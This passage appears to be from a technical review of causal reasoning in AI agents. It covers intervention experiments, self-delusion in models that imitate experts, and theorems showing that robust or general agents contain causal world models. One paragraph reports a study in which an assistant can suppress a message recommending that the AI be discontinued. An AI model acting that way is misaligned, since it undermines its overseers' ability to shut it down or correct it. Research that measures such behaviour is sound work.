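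Intervention can also help determine the direction of an arrow. In one example, two agents stepped left or right together, one leading and the other usually copying it. Based on the record of their steps, each was equally likely to be the leader. The researchers then forced the red agent to step left. If the blue agent stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.82, and if blue stepped left, it fell to 0.36.

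These were small networks in simple grid worlds, and the work is now mainly of historical interest as a demonstration of the method. Someone has to think of the right variable to change, which was easy when the floor visibly changed colour. An agent that passes a test may still depend on a variable that nobody changed. Déletang and colleagues describe the process as labour-intensive and did not calculate how uncertain their estimates were.

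Researchers now run similar experiments on language models. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measures how changes to a model's environment affect how often it acts against human intentions. In one environment, an assistant that prioritises workplace messages can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The researchers vary factors such as whether the AI's goals conflict with those of the humans, whether the unsanctioned action would work, and whether the instructions warn against misbehaviour. Other language models judge the results. Most of the misbehaviour the researchers found was relatively harmless.

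*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) intervenes on models' internal states while they play against one another. It points out that changing one action changes the history on which all later decisions depend. The experiment must therefore regenerate the rest of the game, because comparing only the next output could miss the main consequence. Unrolling the loop shows that an action's descendants include every later reading, memory and action.

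Observing an agent can help predict what it will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from some of its answers, such as its probability estimates, and uses them to predict its decisions. More capable models were more consistent across settings, so predicting them accurately required less information about each setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived theoretical limits on such predictions. Even if we assume a model of the world guides the agent, records of its behaviour only narrow down what it will do in a new environment.

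### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An AI model trained on records of an expert can confuse seeing an action with setting it when the model starts to act for itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one, so someone who sees the expert open box 1 can be certain that the prize is in it.

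A model that has learned from these records has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like any other event in the records, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, didn't depend on the location of the prize. The location is a confounder, and the model should treat its own choice as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a *self-delusion*.

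The error can persist despite contrary evidence. In the second example, a gambler repeatedly chooses one of five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert in the records knows which arm is best, and pulls that arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Losing is three times as likely on an inferior arm as on the best one, so the odds of arm 3 being best, against any other arm, should fall to a third of their previous value, and its probability should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. But the expert would have pulled arm 3 six times as often if it were the best arm, so a model that counts its own pull as evidence also multiplies the odds by six. The odds then double, and the probability rises to 0.33. With this error, every pull raises the model's probability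 that the pulled arm is best, even when the pull wins nothing.

Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model counted its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

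The correct rule for choosing the next action is

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_{0:t}), o_{0:t})$$

where $o_{0:t}$ are the results of its past actions $a_{0:t}$. In practice, the model can draw a guess about the hidden fact from its current beliefs and then act as the expert would if that guess were true. The results of its actions still count as evidence, but the fact that it chose them doesn't.

The argument applies to language models too, because they learn from text whose writers knew things that the text doesn't state. If a model makes up a claim and then treats it as though an informed person had written it, the model wrongly counts the claim as evidence that the claim is true. Training the model on a lot of its own text can reinforce this error. The effect is small when the rest of the conversation already reveals the hidden facts. For example, if the prize were visible, the model's choice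 of box would provide no further information about where the prize is.

### Learning by acting and learning from records

Schulte and Poupart show that an agent that learns from its own actions avoids this error. They call the general requirement *observation-equivalence*: the agent whose behaviour produced the data must base its decisions on the same observations as the agent that learns from the data.

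Learning from someone else's records can satisfy this requirement. AlphaGo was first trained on games between human masters. Both players in Go can see the whole board, so a master's moves did not depend on any hidden part of the game. Driving records are riskier because a human driver may brake after seeing the tail light of the car in front, while the data contain only the cars' speeds and positions. The tail light then influences both the driver's action and the chance of an accident, but the learner can't take it into account.

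More records of the same kind don't solve the problem. In the example with the boxes, a million runs by the expert would all end with a prize, and none would show what happens after a wrong choice. Ortega and colleagues explain that the difficulty remains even if the records contain every possible sequence of actions and results. If the learner chooses an action that differs from the expert's in one record, it can't continue from another record that contains its own choice, because the hidden fact may have been different there. The learner therefore needs some assumption about what the expert knew.

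An expert who knows the hidden fact and is available during training can help. The learner predicts the expert's action and then acts itself. The expert reveals what they would have done in that situation, and training improves the learner's prediction of that answer. Because the learner's own actions don't depend on the hidden fact, the learner stops treating them as evidence about it. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching*. They describe achieving the same result from records alone as an open problem.

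An agent can't answer every causal question by acting, either. Schulte and Poupart find that questions asked in hindsight need more than conditional probabilities. Suppose the lamp is known to be off, the agent presses the button, and the lamp stays off. Would it have come on if the agent had left the button alone? In the equations given earlier, the same noise term that makes a press fail also makes an untouched lamp change, so the lamp would certainly have come on. If failed presses and spontaneous changes have independent causes, the probability is only 0.1. Both versions give the same results for every experiment on the lamp, so the agent can't learn which is right by pressing the button, however many times it does so.

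### Agents that adapt to changes in their environment

An agent that followed the floor to the pill failed as soon as someone moved the pill. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that never failed such tests would have to know the causal structure of its environment.

The theorem concerns one decision, represented by an influence diagram, in an environment that *local interventions* can alter. These change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by setting, shifting or inverting its value. A *mixture* is a random choice among several such interventions, with given probabilities. The agent knows which mixture applies and must choose a good policy without further training. For almost all decision problems that meet the theorem's assumptions, the best policies under all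 possible mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility.

A bet on the lamp's sensor shows how policies can reveal this information. An agent must guess the next reading without seeing it, and earns 1 if it is right. An experimenter tells it that, with probability $q$, the lamp will be switched on and the sensor left to work normally. Otherwise, the reading will be forced to "off". If the sensor detects a lit lamp with probability $r$, the reading is "on" with probability $qr$, and the best guess is "on" when $qr$ exceeds 1/2. An agent that always guesses best changes its answer at $q = 0.625$. The experimenter can then calculate

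$$r = \frac{1}{2q} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.625} = 0.8$$

without ever looking at the sensor. The agent's guesses also reveal the direction of the arrow. If the reading determined the lamp, switching the lamp on or off would make no difference to the best guess. This is the arrow from $E_0$ to $S_0$, whose direction no amount of observation could establish.

An imperfect agent's policies still determine an approximate causal model if its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best expected utility, is always small. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows may be impossible to detect. In the lamp bet, an agent with a regret of at most 0.05 might change its guess anywhere between $q = 0.594$ and $q = 0.656$, which would put the sensor's accuracy between 0.76 and 0.84. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can calculate good policies for altered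 environments.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model of the environment includes all common causes.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single policy suits every environment.
- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including those it can't observe.

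The second assumption excludes most agents in a perception-action loop, including the lamp agent, whose presses matter only because they change the lamp. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension to decisions that act through the environment. The fourth assumption is very demanding. An agent that adapts to a few kinds of change may need to know only part of the causal graph.

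The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases. Suppose one variable affects only the spread of a second, and the utility depends only on the second variable's average. Changing the first variable then never changes the best decision, so the agent has no reason to know about that variable.

The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's policies, not that the model exists as a separate part of the agent or that the agent reasons with it. It also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent, which may be impossible if the training data don't determine the causal structure.

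### Agents that pursue many goals

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in a single, unchanging environment. Their agent sees the full state and receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one". The environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

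We can find out what an agent knows by offering it a choice between two goals. For example, an agent that sees the lamp could aim either for at least $k$ successes in ten presses or for fewer than $k$, and show its choice by its first action. If each press works with probability 0.9, at least nine will succeed with probability 0.74, but all ten with probability only 0.35. A competent agent therefore switches from the first goal to the second when $k$ rises from 9 to 10, and we can infer from the switch that presses work about nine times in ten.

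Richens and colleagues prove that an investigator can recover every transition probability in this way. Let $P$ be the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ the one recovered from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent can handle sequences of up to $n$ goals, and its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

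For a press that works with probability 0.9, a perfect agent that can handle 101 successive goals gives an error of at most 0.042. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.060. A fairly unreliable agent can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long sequences of goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare transitions, where a small absolute error can be many times the true probability.

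An agent that cares only about the next step can act optimally if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any transition probability from such an agent's choices.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell at about the rate the theorem would predict as the agents learned to pursue longer sequences.

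This theorem, too, is about what can be learned from a policy. *World model* has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be viewed as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't establish whether an agent uses its model to plan. They also didn't determine what an agent must know about hidden variables when it sees only part of the state, as the lamp agent does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to such settings, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also derives results for decisions under uncertainty.

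A model that is good enough for achieving new goals may not be enough for coping with a changed environment. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ change in the same time step, and each may depend on everything in the step before. The same transition probabilities usually fit both an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ and an arrow from $Y$ to $X$. An agent can use those probabilities to plan for new goals without knowing the arrow's direction, but it needs the direction to perform well after someone interferes with $X$, because the interference will affect $Y$ only if the arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$.
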